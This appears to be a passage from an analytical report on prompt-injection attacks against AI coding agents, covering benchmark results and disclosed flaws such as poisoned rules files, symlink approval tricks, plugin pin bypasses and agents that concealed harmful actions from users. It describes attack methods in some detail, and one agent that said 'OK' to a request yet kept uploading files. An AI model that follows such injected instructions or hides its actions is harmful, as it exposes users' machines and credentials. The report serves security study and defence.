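TV is the *total variation distance*, which is 1 if the two kinds of passage never produce the same numbers and 0 if their numbers follow the same distribution. At a distance of 0.98, even the ideal observer would mislabel 1% of passages. Training also covers only finitely many of the endless ways to phrase or encode an attack. From these two limits, Pant and colleagues conclude that a model that processes trusted and untrusted text together can't guarantee perfect protection by itself.

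The argument is weaker than the word "proof" suggests. For the later layers, where the model has the context it needs to identify a source, Pant and colleagues assume rather than prove that the two kinds of passage overlap. Their definition of security is also so strict that a model would violate it by carrying out a harmless request in plain English but refusing the same request in code, even if nobody had hijacked the model. The result doesn't estimate how often attacks succeed. It also doesn't cover systems in which a separate program decides which actions to allow, so it supports building such programs more than giving up on agents.

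The more practical reply is that developers don't need a perfect defense, because training has made attacks much less likely to succeed. OpenAI uses automated attackers to find new prompt injections, trains its models against them, and says this has uncovered attack strategies before they appeared in the wild. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI says it's had to protect its Atlas AI browser*, the company is optimistic that this process can keep reducing real-world risk.

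The benefit depends on how many attempts an attacker gets. If each malicious issue has a 1% chance of success and the attempts are independent, an attacker who files 100 of them has a 63% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). Cutting the rate to 0.1% reduces this to about 10%, a real improvement but probably not enough to protect a payment key. In practice, attempts are not independent, because attackers learn from failures and defenders can block an account that keeps trying. Success rates also depend on which attacks a tester uses. Ye and colleagues tested models from 2025 and found that ordinary injections mostly failed while a new form often worked, which suggests that the models had partly learned to recognise familiar attacks.

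A second reply is that companies already employ people who can be tricked. In March 2026, OpenAI compared advanced injections to social engineering, the manipulation of people into giving away access or information, and wrote that detecting them can be as hard as detecting a lie. Companies limit the harm a deceived employee can do by capping how much a clerk can refund and requiring a second signature for large payments.

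The Decoder objects that the comparison shifts blame away from OpenAI, since users can learn to resist scams but fixing the flaw in a model is the company's responsibility. The point about responsibility is fair, but the technical argument is less convincing, because developers can train models too, and one update can improve every copy. Every copy also has the same weaknesses, so an attacker can practise on a private copy of an agent until a trick works and then use it on thousands of customers. An agent that starts each session with an empty context may also treat every strange request as the first, whereas a clerk who received a hundred of them would probably become suspicious.

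Much of the dispute is about what "solved" means. Neither reply offers a guarantee that holds for every input, as a parameterised query does, and the critics don't deny that better training reduces risk. The triage agent's owner has to consider both how likely a hijacking is and what a hijacked agent could reach. David C recommends limiting the agent's actions with safeguards that don't rely on a language model, and not using a language model at all where the remaining risk is unacceptable.

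Those safeguards face a similar difficulty. A program can easily enforce "never open the private repository". The owner may prefer "never publish anything sensitive", but then something has to decide what counts as sensitive. If the harness leaves that decision to a second language model, an attacker can try to mislead that model too. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* treats translating such preferences into enforceable rules as an open research problem.

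## Controlled tests of hijacking and misuse

In a controlled test of prompt injection, researchers plant hidden instructions in material that an agent will read, give the agent an ordinary task, and record whether it follows the hidden instructions. The *attack success rate* is the share of attempts in which it does. Published rates for coding agents range from 0.1% to over 90%. Much of that range comes from differences between the tests in the attacker's skill, the number of tries and what the testers count as success. Separate tests cover misuse, in which the user openly asks the agent to do harm.

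### A poisoned rules file

Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Your AI, My Shell*, built AIShellJack, a program that automatically runs injection tests on commercial coding tools. They made 314 *payloads*, the hidden instructions that an attack delivers, from a library of commands that security teams use to check whether their defences detect intruders. The payloads cover 70 techniques in MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of real attackers' methods. Most payloads described only the goal, so the agent had to work out the command itself. Liu and colleagues removed words such as "steal" that might have alerted the model, and presented each job as a debugging step that had to come before any other work.

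The researchers put the payloads in rules files from a popular public collection and paired the files with five open-source projects of 1,400 to 10,000 lines. AIShellJack opened each project in Cursor or GitHub Copilot, asked the agent to reorganise the code according to the rules file, and logged the commands the agent ran. Both tools had permission to run commands without asking. Each test ran once, for at most three minutes.

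In Auto mode, where Cursor selects the model, the success rate ranged from 66.9% to 84.1% across projects. The researchers then compared tools and models on one project, a search engine written in TypeScript.

| Model | In Cursor | In GitHub Copilot |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen by Cursor (Auto mode) | 83.4% | Not available |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 69.1% | 52.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73.9% (76.8% elsewhere in the paper) | 41.1% |

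Both models were harder to hijack in Copilot than in Cursor. Gemini was more vulnerable than Claude in Cursor but less vulnerable in Copilot, so the model's training alone can't explain the results, although the experiment doesn't show which part of each harness made the difference. The attacks also failed in different ways. With Gemini in Copilot, the agent ran only ordinary development commands in 44.9% of tests. With Claude in Cursor, attacks most often failed because the agent ran no commands at all.

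The success rates by technique are averages over the five projects in Cursor's Auto mode. Attacks that explored the machine, for example by listing its settings, succeeded 91.1% of the time. The rate was 71.5% for gaining higher privileges, 68.2% for accessing passwords and keys, and 62.7% for *persistence* (leaving a way back in). Sending data out had the lowest rate, 55.6%, but only nine payloads tested this.

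AIShellJack defined success loosely, counting an attack if the agent ran at least a fifth of the expected command, or any part of it that wasn't routine set-up. Liu and colleagues checked 339 of the 2,826 results by hand and found that the program had classified 99.1% correctly, but that only 89.6% of the successful attacks had carried out the whole malicious action. If only those attacks counted, the 83.4% success rate against Cursor would be roughly 75%.

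To check whether the attacks depended on the request telling the agent to follow the poisoned file, the researchers tried 20 of the payloads with four other requests. The attacks worked 15 times with the original request and 18 or 19 times with each of the others, including one that only asked for a new README file. The wording of the payload made far more difference. When the researchers kept the debugging excuse but removed the heading that made the job compulsory, none of the 20 attacks worked. That result also suggests that AIShellJack rarely scored ordinary work as a successful attack, at least for the data-collection attacks in this smaller test.

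Another variant targeted users who restrict the agent's use of the terminal. Its payload was an instruction to put the harmful command in the project's main program file, where it would run whenever the developer ran the program. The agent created the file in 297 of 314 tests, and in 277 of those the file contained recognisable parts of the attack.

In their 2026 article, Liu and colleagues call the threat "systemic, not incidental" because the attacks worked across programming languages, tools and models. Their data show that none of the five combinations was safe. But the attacks succeeded half as often in the safest combination as in the least safe, which is a large difference for someone choosing a tool. The article reports the same versions of Cursor and Copilot as the 2025 paper, so it provides no new measurement. The attacks used plain language and a single fixed template, and a determined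 attacker in 2025 could probably have done better. These results don't show whether the same payloads would work on the agents of late 2026.

### A public competition

A fixed template tests only the attacks that its writers thought of. Gray Swan, a company that tests the security of AI systems, instead paid the public to find attacks. This is a form of *red teaming*, in which people attack a system to expose its weaknesses. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes the three-week competition, which offered $40,000 in prizes. The 464 participants made 271,588 attempts on 13 models, and 8,648 of the attempts succeeded.

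There were 41 scenarios, 15 of them about coding, though the published results leave out four from a trial round. Each scenario began with a prepared conversation in which the agent was already at work. In a coding scenario, the agent might be reviewing a pull request in a copy of a real project. The participant could write one piece of text that an outsider could plausibly control, such as the pull request's description. The goal might be to get the agent to approve the change or insert a *backdoor*, a hidden way into the finished program.

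In most scenarios, participants had to get the agent to take the harmful action and hide it from the user in its final message. A program checked for the action, and a language model judged whether the message hid it. Concealment matters because few users read the full log of tool calls.

Attacks succeeded least often against Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 (0.5%) and most often against Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro (8.5%). At least one attack succeeded against Opus 4.5 in 13 of the 37 scenarios, and against Gemini in all 37. Across all models, coding agents were harder to hijack (2.51%) than agents that operated a screen and mouse (3.13%) or called other tools (4.82%). Dziemian and colleagues suggest that the coding conversations, which came from real agent sessions, may have resembled the models' safety training.

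Other reasonable definitions would give quite different percentages. The published 8.5% for Gemini counts only attempts in which it both took the harmful action, which it did about 16% of the time, and hid it, which it did in about 53% of those cases. Opus 4.5 hid the action less often, in 23.7% of cases, so it must have taken the action in about 2% of attempts. The percentages also depend on the denominator. Participants could try an attack, read the agent's response and submit it for judging only if it looked promising. The 8,648 successes are 3.2% of all attempts but 12.8% of the 67,634 submissions.

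Dziemian and colleagues seem to overstate their case when they call their success rates an upper bound on how vulnerable the agents are to a single message. They reason that participants could see the whole conversation and knew exactly which action to trigger, while real attackers usually have to guess both. But the rates average over beginners and abandoned drafts, and a few skilled people contributed a disproportionate share of the successes. A skilled attacker with the same information could therefore have a higher success rate than the average.

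The researchers reran 2,679 of the successful attacks on every model. Attacks that had worked on Alibaba's Qwen3 VL never worked on Opus 4.5, while attacks that had worked on Opus 4.5 succeeded 44% to 81% of the time on the other models. One family of 63 almost identical attacks used a false story that the agent was in a simulation with its own control panel. Attacks from this family worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. A person who finds a way past the most robust model therefore has a good chance against many others, even without knowing which one the victim uses.

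More capable models were only slightly more robust, and the correlation (−0.31) could easily be due to chance. People kept finding successful attacks as the competition went on, roughly in proportion to the number of attempts.

### Newer models against a fixed list

Gray Swan turns the attacks from its competitions into a benchmark. Anthropic used it in the system card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, with 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks that had worked on several models. According to the card, an attacker's chance of succeeding at least once against Fable 5.1 is 0.1% in 1 attempt, 0.7% in 10 and 1.0% in 15. Among other developers' models, Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash had the lowest rate at 15 attempts, 9.2%, and most of the others were between 24% and 53%.

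The comparison has some problems. Gray Swan tested the Claude models without their protection against injections but with the classifiers that block dangerous requests. As Anthropic understands it, Gray Swan tested other companies' models through their public services, with whatever protection those included. Anthropic also left out models that participants had targeted in the competitions, because attacks tailored to a model make it look worse than a model nobody had attacked. This is a fair way to compare new models, but it means every model on the chart faced attacks designed for other models.

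Developers may also have an advantage on a fixed list of attacks. Gray Swan gives each participating laboratory the attacks that worked on its own models and on open-weight ones, to help it improve. If a developer trains on these attacks, its next model will probably resist similar ones in the benchmark, which also benefits customers, but the score becomes a weaker measure of resistance to attacks that nobody has thought of yet.

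Gray Swan replaces old attacks to keep its tests current. In June 2026, Anthropic called Mythos 5's result on a Gray Swan benchmark the lowest yet seen. The Fable 5.1 card later reported results on a newer set of attacks. Fable 5, which uses the same underlying model as Mythos 5, did worse on them than both Opus 5 and Fable 5.1.

The competition continued through 2026, with rounds as late as August, according to *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). In that report, the developer Reflection gives results from Gray Swan tests of its own model. Reflection also co-sponsors a three-week contest against the harnesses of agents already on sale. This contest should come closer to testing what customers buy than tests of a model in a prepared conversation do.

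### What repeated attempts add

If every attempt has the same chance of success, *p*, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is:

`P = 1 − (1 − p)^k`

If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ. For Opus 5, *p* is 0.4%, so the formula predicts 1 − 0.996¹⁵, or about 5.8%, after 15 attempts. The measured figure was 4.8%.

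| Model | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 15 attempts | Formula's prediction for 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% | 1.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% | 5.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% | 8.6% |

Rounding explains the difference for Fable 5.1. The card reports five successes in 7,124 runs, or 0.07%, and with that rate the formula predicts the measured 1.0%, although five successes are too few to reveal much of a pattern. Rounding explains only part of the difference for Opus 5. Its unrounded rate could be as low as 0.35%, but the formula would still predict 5.1%.

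The rest probably arises because some scenarios are much easier to attack than others. Suppose Opus 5 resisted every attack in seven out of every eight scenarios, and each attempt in the remaining eighth had a 3.2% chance of success. The average would still be 0.4%. After 15 attempts, the attacker would have succeeded in 38.6% of the vulnerable scenarios and none of the others, or 4.8% overall, which matches the measured figure. For 10 attempts, the same assumption gives 3.5%, against 3.6% measured. The real scenarios are surely not divided so neatly, but any such inequality has this effect because many of the extra attempts go to scenarios where they are unlikely to succeed.

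Individual attacks also differ in strength. When Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks on the same Claude or GPT model, at least half worked again, far more than would have if every attack had the same chance of success, around 1%.

With 15 attempts the two calculations differ by only one percentage point, but the gap becomes large if an attacker persists. After 1,000 attempts the independence formula gives Opus 5 a 98% chance of failing at least once, while the example with one vulnerable scenario in eight can never go above 12.5%. An older result reported by VentureBeat shows that this difference is real. An attack on Claude Opus 4.6, operating a screen and mouse without safeguards, succeeded 17.8% of the time at one attempt and 78.6% by the 200th. If the attempts were independent, the second figure would be nearly 100%. The 78.6% equals 11 out of 14, and Anthropic's later version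 of this test has 14 scenarios, so the attack probably failed every time in three of them.

An owner can't rely on that ceiling, though, because it applies only to one set of scenarios and attacks, and a real attacker who keeps failing will try something new.

### An attacker trained on the test

In an *adaptive attack*, the attacker adjusts the attack to the particular defence it faces. Anthropic warns in the Fable 5.1 card that fixed lists of known attacks can give a false sense of security. It also reports tests with Shade, an automated attacker from Gray Swan that searches for attacks, uses reinforcement learning to learn from what works, and draws on human experts. Gray Swan trains Shade against earlier Claude models on 40 coding scenarios, then runs it against the new models on the same scenarios, with 200 attempts at each.

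Gray Swan has also built a stronger version, trained for longer and on more varied attacks. The table gives results for models that reason before they answer. The *probes* in the last column are an added safeguard that checks tool results for injections before the model acts on them.

| Model | Original Shade: attempts that succeeded | Scenarios broken | Stronger Shade: attempts that succeeded | Scenarios broken | Stronger Shade, with probes |
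|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 31 of 40 | 56.87% | 38 of 40 | 12.80% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9.70% | 31 of 40 | 86.87% | 40 of 40 | 34.09% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.68% | 27 of 40 | 90.93% | 40 of 40 | 18.21% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.30% | 7 of 40 | 19.47% | 36 of 40 | 15.76% |

A buyer who saw only one of these columns could easily choose the wrong model. Opus 5 looks considerably safer than Fable 5.1 against the original attacker but much less safe against the stronger one. Ignoring the probes, Sonnet 5, a smaller and cheaper model, is the most robust in both tests. When it answers without reasoning first, the stronger attacker succeeds in 40.30% of attempts, about twice the rate when it reasons first.

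Anthropic considers the stronger test highly permissive, and it is right that few criminals could practise on their victim's exact task and then make 200 attempts. But criminals don't need a high success rate, since getting into one project in a thousand may be enough for them.

Fable's scores are harder to interpret because many of the coding scenarios trigger its fallback to Opus 4.8. In the original Shade test, Opus 4.8 answered 95% of the valid requests to Fable 5.1, and no attack succeeded in the 369 that Fable 5.1 answered itself. In the stronger test, Opus 4.8 answered about 64%, and no attack succeeded in the 2,826 that Fable 5.1 answered. Since 56.87% of all attempts in that test succeeded, attacks must have succeeded in nearly nine out of ten of the requests Opus 4.8 answered.

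Fable 5.1 may have received weaker attacks than Opus 4.8, because the classifiers presumably sent the requests with the most dangerous-looking content to Opus 4.8. The results therefore don't show that Fable 5.1 itself is almost immune. To test that, Gray Swan would have to run the same attacks on Fable 5.1 with the fallback switched off, but Anthropic now requires outside testers to leave its blocking classifiers on.

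Customers, however, get the two models combined, so the combined rate is the relevant one for them. That rate may already have changed. Help Net Security reports that Anthropic recorded about 60% fewer cybersecurity blocks in early testing of Fable 5.2 than with Fable 5.1. If Fable 5.2 resists injections better than Opus 4.8, fewer blocks should mean fewer hijackings, but the 5.1 results can't establish that.

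Attacks succeeded less often outside coding. Shade succeeded twice in 2,800 attempts on Fable 5.1 as it operated a screen and mouse. In a web browsing test with ten attempts at each of 110 scenarios, attackers succeeded 29 times without safeguards, and a fallback model was answering in 21 of those cases. Anthropic also corrected an error that affected earlier cards, in which some models had reasoned during runs labelled as having no reasoning.

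### How 85% and 1% can both be true

In a January 2026 review of 78 studies, Maloyan and Namiot conclude that adaptive attacks succeed more than 85% of the time against the best defences. That figure and Anthropic's 1.0% measure different things, so the gap between them doesn't mean that either is wrong. The review's figure is also less reliable than it appears.

The review ran no experiments of its own. For adaptive attacks it relies on *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), in which Nasr and colleagues tested published defences. Maloyan and Namiot list six of these defences, all programs that try to detect an injection. Their makers had reported that fewer than 12% of attacks got through, but between 78% and 93% did once the attackers adapted to each detector. The "over 85%" figure is therefore better read as an average of the six than as a rate for each. It also applies to add-on detectors,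 whereas the Gray Swan benchmark tests a model that Anthropic trained to resist injections.

The review's second 85% figure measures something different. In a benchmark of MCP attacks, at least 85% of attack types worked on at least one platform. The success rate on any single platform could be much lower. For example, if an attack had an independent 32% chance of working on each of five platforms, it would work on at least one of them about 85% of the time (1 − 0.68⁵), but someone using only one platform would face a 32% chance.

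Some of the review's details are unreliable. Its abstract gives 42 attack techniques and 18 defences, but its introduction gives 31 and 12. It also misreports AIShellJack's results, giving stealing data the highest success rate, at 84%, and persistence the lowest, at 41%. Those figures are the highest and lowest success rates across projects and tools. Stealing data had the lowest rate of any category, and persistence succeeded in 62.7% of tests.

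The definition of success differs even within a single paper. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, human contestants had to get the agent to complete both the user's task and their own, while automated attacks only had to get it to complete the attacker's task. Hijacking an agent that never finished the user's task would therefore count as a success only for an automated attack.

| Result | What the researchers attacked | How they attacked it | What counted as success |
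|---|---|---|---|
| 41–84% (Liu and colleagues) | Cursor and Copilot in 2025, with no approval needed | A fixed template in a rules file, one run per payload | The agent ran a recognisable part of the harmful command |
| 0.5–8.5% (Dziemian and colleagues) | 13 models, mostly from 2025 | Members of the public, with many drafts | Usually a harmful action that the agent also hid |
| 78–93% (Maloyan and Namiot, from Nasr and colleagues) | Six injection detectors | Attacks revised against each detector | For automated attacks, the attacker's task alone |
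| 1.0% (Anthropic) | Fable 5.1 with its fallback | 15 attempts from a list of older attacks | At least one success in 15 |
| 56.87% (Anthropic) | Fable 5.1 with its fallback | An attacker trained on the same 40 scenarios | Each attempt counted separately |

The last two rows come from the same system card, so the gap between the review's results and the developer's is no larger than the gap between two of the developer's own tests. Opus 4.8 allows an even closer comparison because it answered some of the requests in both. On the fixed list, an attack succeeded in one of its 1,653 runs (0.06%). Against the stronger Shade attacker, Opus 4.8 failed to resist about 89% of the time. The scenarios also differed, so the attacker doesn't account for all of that increase.

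For a public repository where strangers can file issues, the low figures are the better guide to the risk from someone who pastes in an old attack. An owner who expects a skilled attacker to target the project should give more weight to the high figures. VentureBeat reported in February 2026 that Opus 4.6 withstood all 200 attempts in a constrained coding environment without any safeguards. Given the Shade results, a result like that seems to reflect the attacker's limits more than the model's resistance.

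Few developers publish enough detail for such comparisons. In a February headline, VentureBeat presented Anthropic as the only developer to release these numbers. By November, Reflection was also reporting Gray Swan tests. A company that publishes a 57% failure rate can look worse than one that publishes nothing, but buyers should not penalize it for publishing.

### Requests that the agent should refuse

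To test for misuse, Anthropic gave Mythos 5.1 the standard Claude Code tools and 61 requests that break its rules, for example to write malware or software that monitors people without their consent. It also gave the model 61 sensitive but permitted requests, such as testing a website for vulnerabilities. Anthropic ran each request ten times, without the additional safeguards that a product may have.

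Mythos 5.1 completed 98.4% of the permitted runs and refused 90.3% of the malicious ones, so about 59 of 610 malicious runs went ahead. Anthropic doesn't break those 59 down by request. The risk depends on how they are distributed, and different distributions could produce nearly the same average. If the model always agreed to the same six requests, a user who repeated any of the other 55 would be unlikely to get help. If it agreed to each request about one time in ten, a user who asked ten times would have a 65% chance of getting help (1 − 0.9¹⁰).

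The test includes permitted requests because a model could get a perfect score on the malicious ones by refusing everything. Opus 5 refused 83.6% of the malicious runs and completed 99.7% of the permitted ones, while Sonnet 5 refused 90.7% and completed 96.9%. Anthropic found that Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than its predecessor, Sonnet 4.6, but also refused more legitimate ones, which interrupts security teams' normal work.

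Opus 5 refused least often of these models in Claude Code, but most often in a similar test with 112 harmful tasks on a computer's desktop and command line. It refused 93.75% of those tasks, compared with 85.71% for Mythos 5.1. A model's refusal rate in one kind of harness therefore does not reliably predict its behaviour in another.

A refusal also doesn't show what a model could do if it agreed. To measure that, Anthropic had a variant of Mythos 5.1 with reduced safety training run deceptive political campaigns in a simulated social network. Its median score in the harder of two scenarios was 28.5 out of 32. The fully trained version refused to take part. The campaigns targeted language models, so a high score doesn't establish that real voters would have believed the campaigns.

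The coding test is also limited because its requests are fixed, while a real user can invent a cover story. A criminal can claim to be a security consultant whose client has approved the break-in, and the agent usually has no way to check. In a separate automated audit, Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 accepted unverifiable claims of authorisation more readily than Opus 5 did, even though Mythos 5.1 refused the 61 malicious requests more often.

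## Security flaws found in shipped coding agents

Security researchers also attack the products that customers install. A single working attack is enough to prove a flaw. Researchers usually build a harmless demonstration, called a *proof of concept*, and report it privately to the vendor. The vendor fixes the flaw or disputes it, and the researchers then publish. A confirmed flaw often gets a number in CVE, a public catalogue of vulnerabilities, and a severity score of up to 10. The worst flaws allow *remote code execution*, meaning an attacker can run programs on someone else's machine.

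A demonstration that leads to a patch is strong evidence that an attack was possible. It doesn't show how often the attack would succeed, because researchers publish the version that worked and rarely count the ones that failed. It also doesn't show that any criminal has used the flaw. Many finders also have something to sell. Wiz's *GhostApproval* promotes the company's own detection software, and AIR's *Plugin4Shell* notes that customers of AIR's plugin marketplace were unaffected. The AI Now Institute published its exploit as a warning against government and industry plans to speed up the use of AI in cyberdefence. These interests give readers more reason to distrust the headlines than the exploits, which the vendors could check for themselves.

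### An approval prompt that named the wrong file

A *symbolic link* is a file that only points to another file. Writing to the link changes the file it points to, and attackers have abused this on Unix systems for decades.

In February 2026, Wiz tested a symbolic link attack on coding agents. It put a link named `project_settings.json` into a project and pointed it at `~/.ssh/authorized_keys`, which lists the keys that allow login to the user's machine without a password. The project's README file contained a line to add to the settings, and that line was the attacker's key. A user who asked an agent to set up the project could therefore give the attacker access to the machine.

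The trick worked in six products, though what the user saw varied.

| Product | What the user saw | Vendor's response by 8 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | A request to edit `project_settings.json` | Anthropic rejected the report, but current versions warn about links |
| Cursor | A proposed change under the link's name | Fixed in version 3.0 |
| Google Antigravity | A permission request under the link's name | Fixed in May |
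| Amazon Q Developer | An "Undo" button, after the agent had written the file | Fixed in language server 1.69.0, which normally updates itself |
| Windsurf | "Accept" and "Reject" buttons, after the agent had written the file | Acknowledged the report, no fix yet |
| Augment | Nothing | Acknowledged the report, no fix yet |

In Claude Code, the model's written reasoning included the fact that the settings file was really a configuration file for the command line. The user needed this information, but the harness left it out of the dialog, which read only, "Make this edit to project_settings.json?" Augment also followed links when it read files. When Wiz asked it about cloud keys in a project, it opened a file of fake credentials outside the project and reported in the chat that they were there.

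Google, Amazon and Cursor each released a fix about three months after Wiz reported the flaw. ITPro's *Flaws in some of the most popular AI coding tools left developers* reports that all three rated the flaw high or critical, and that there is no evidence that anyone has exploited it.

### A pinned plugin that could change

The security company AIR published Plugin4Shell on 17 September 2026. It required no action from a user who already had a plugin installed, whereas the GhostApproval attack on Claude Code required the user to approve an edit.

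A plugin can pass a marketplace's review and turn malicious later. To prevent this, marketplaces *pin* a plugin to the version they reviewed. They record its hash, a string of 40 characters that identifies one snapshot of the code, and the agent is supposed to install only that snapshot. *Plugin4Shell* (Constantin, 2026) explains that the agents asked for the pinned snapshot but never checked that they had received it.

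The gap matters because Git, the system that stores the versions of most software, allows a *branch*, one of a project's lines of development, to have a name that looks exactly like a hash. When a name matches both a branch and a snapshot, Git uses the branch. Whoever controlled a plugin's repository could name a branch after the pinned hash, put different code in it and make it the default. Claude Code, Codex or GitHub Copilot would then install that code and report that it had installed the reviewed version. Google's Gemini CLI, a command-line agent, had a variant of the same flaw that used a branch called `FETCH_HEAD`. In each case, one extra line of code would have fixed the flaw by comparing the installed snapshot with the pin and stopping if they differed.

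Claude Code and Codex update plugins in the background by default, according to Help Net Security's *Zero-click RCE vulnerability hit four major AI coding agents, two remain unpatched*. A malicious version of a plugin could therefore reach existing users the next time the marketplace moved the plugin's pin to a newer version.

An attacker could have reached far fewer agents than the millions that AIR's headline describes as affected. The attacker first had to control the repository of a plugin that the victim used. For every agent except Gemini CLI, the repository also had to be on a host that allows branch names that look like hashes, which Bitbucket and privately run servers do but GitHub does not. Judging by AIR's earlier work, gaining control of a plugin is not especially hard. A malicious skill that AIR built spread to more than 26,000 agents, and the company counted 925 skills, affecting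 134,000 agents, that had been or could be hijacked through their repositories. Those figures concern control of a plugin, not the pin bypass, for which AIR has proofs of concept against all four agents.

Anthropic fixed the Plugin4Shell flaw in Claude Code 2.1.179, and OpenAI fixed it in Codex 0.146.0. Microsoft, which owns GitHub, had released no patch for Copilot by late September. IlSoftware.it's *Plugin4Shell, falla zero-click negli agenti AI* reports that GitHub said its platform blocks the misleading branch names, and that the researchers objected that Copilot also supports repositories hosted elsewhere. On 6 October, Digital Matters' *Plugin4Shell* (2026) listed the same two fixed versions and still described the problem as only partly fixed.

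Google has retired Gemini CLI and won't fix it, so existing installations stay vulnerable. Google advises users to move to Antigravity, which has no such pinning system. Antigravity therefore can't have the same flaw, but its users need some other protection against plugins that change after review.

### Agents that read strangers' issues

Some companies run coding agents in automated pipelines, where each new issue or pull request starts an agent and nobody approves its steps. The web shop's triage agent would be an example. Elad Meged of Novee Security, who builds agents for automated penetration testing, attacked the pipelines that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI use on their own public repositories. He presented the full attacks at the Black Hat security conference in August 2026. Mynavi News counts three flaws in Claude Code and one each in Gemini CLI and Codex.

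In Anthropic's pipeline, the harness approved a command that looked safe, and a later step published the output by default. Neither step was unreasonable alone, but together they could post the pipeline's secret keys where a stranger could read them. Anthropic patched the flaw and paid Meged a bounty, and he then found another flaw. He told Help Net Security, for *An AI agent can pass every safety check and still leak secrets* (2026), that each patch showed him where the boundary had moved and so where to look next. SC Media's *AI coding tools vulnerable to malicious GitHub issues* reports that one of the later attacks hid stolen data in requests to a Hugging Face repository the attacker controlled.

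The Gemini CLI flaw received the maximum severity score of 10. The harness failed to enforce a restriction the operator had set, and an attacker could read credentials held by the program that launched the agent. With a stolen GitHub token, the attacker might have changed the code of Gemini CLI, which other companies install.

OpenAI's pipeline used two agents in sequence to find duplicate issues. They shared a working folder, and the harness was supposed to stop the first agent from changing `AGENTS.md`, a rules file. A flaw in this protection let a hijacked first agent write instructions there, which the second loaded as trusted.

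The vendors fixed all five flaws before Novee published, according to Mynavi News. But in *클로드 코드 원격실행 결함, 앤트로픽 “설계대로” 해명*, a Korean report on two Claude Code flaws presented at Black Hat, 송 (2026) quotes Anthropic's reply, "as designed", so the company may not have accepted every finding as a fault. Novee also found similar configurations in more than 100 public repositories. Their owners can't rely on updating the agent alone, and Novee advised them to review their workflows and limit what the agents' tokens can do.

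Other researchers had warned of this a few months earlier. Techzine's *AI agents on GitHub leak API keys via prompt injection* describes how Aonan Guan and colleagues at Johns Hopkins University stole keys from Claude Code, Gemini CLI and Copilot pipelines by putting instructions in the titles and text of pull requests and issues. GitHub had removed secrets from the environment of the commands that Copilot ran, but left them in the parent program, where a command could still read them. Novee later reported the same weakness in Gemini CLI.

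### A security review that ran the malware

AI Now published an exploit called Friendly Fire on 8 July 2026. Heidy Khlaaf and Boyan Milanov started from the common advice that companies should have agents check open-source libraries for vulnerabilities. They took a copy of geopy, a Python library for looking up places on a map, and added a malicious program called `code_policies` and a script, `security.sh`, that launched it. In the README, they recommended the script as the project's usual security check.

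The AI Now Institute researchers had noticed that Claude Code often inspects a program before running it, so they added the source code of a genuine code checker with the same name as their malicious program. They also copied text from that source code into the malicious program so that the two would seem to match. Then they asked the agent to "perform security testing" on the library. It read the README, examined the script and the program, judged them safe and ran them without asking the user.

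The attack worked on Claude Code versions up to 2.1.199 with Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8. It also worked on Codex 0.142.4 with GPT-5.5, although Khlaaf and Milanov had designed the files for Claude Code and did not change them. Both agents left routine approvals to classifiers, through auto mode in Claude Code and Auto-review in Codex. When the researchers asked Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 directly whether the library contained any prompt injections, neither model found one. Claude Code had, however, caught a much blunter instruction in another library that told agents to delete that library's tests and code.

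The wording of the request probably helped the attack. Running a project's own security checker is a fairly natural response to a request for testing, and an agent that only had to read the code would have less reason to run anything. The result doesn't show that a sandbox would fail, because Khlaaf and Milanov did not try to escape from one. They do point to earlier flaws in Claude Code's sandbox and argue that nobody should treat a sandbox as impermeable.

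No one-line check can fix this flaw, as one does for Plugin4Shell. If a vendor trains its classifier to distrust scripts like this one, an attacker can write a different README. AI Now attributes the flaw to a known problem, the confusion of data with instructions.

### Old bugs with a developer's privileges

Meged said of his own findings that "prompt injection was just the delivery mechanism", and that the vulnerabilities were in how the harness decided what to trust. Other researchers have found many flaws of this kind. *Bad Vibes: Pwning Coding Agents 70 Times With The Same Bugs*, by Ashkenazi and Tsukerman of Palo Alto Networks (2026), sorts the attacks into command injection, file-system flaws and sandbox escapes, all of which programmers knew about before language models existed.

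These bugs are serious because of what the agent has permission to do. A program that only displayed a project's files could mishandle symbolic links in the same way without ever changing a login file. The Hacker News (2025) quoted Aim Labs making this point about an earlier flaw in Cursor, since patched. Outside data arriving through an MCP connection could make the agent run an attacker's commands with "developer-level privileges".

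A model that resists injection better would help with only some of these flaws. It would not stop Plugin4Shell, because the malicious code arrives as a software update that the model doesn't have to read. In the GhostApproval and Novee attacks, a more robust model might ignore the README or the issue, but the bug would remain, and an attacker who found better wording could still exploit it. In Friendly Fire, the model and the classifier misjudged the program, so better judgement would be a partial remedy. A low attack success rate in a model's system card therefore reflects only part of the risk of using the product.

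One advantage for defenders is that a vendor can often remove a harness bug completely. Once Claude Code compares the installed plugin with the pin, rewording the branch name doesn't get around the check. But a harness makes many such decisions, and fixing one may leave the next one vulnerable, as happened with Anthropic's successive patches.

### When the tool itself uploads the code

A harness can also expose private code without an attacker. In July 2026, Hackaday reported that Cereblab had discovered xAI's Grok coding agent uploading the entire codebase it was working on to xAI's servers almost as soon as it started.

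Any agent whose model runs on its developer's servers has to send some code there, because the model needs it as context. Grok's agent also sent the project's whole Git history, which keeps deleted files, including any passwords that programmers saved by mistake and thought they had removed.

When users told the agent never to upload a file, it replied "OK", but the upload began anyway. The harness probably sent the files as a routine step, so nothing the model wrote could stop it. Turning off the setting that allowed xAI to use the code to improve its models did not stop the upload either. A sandbox that blocks unfamiliar addresses would probably not have helped, because the agent needs to reach xAI's servers to work.

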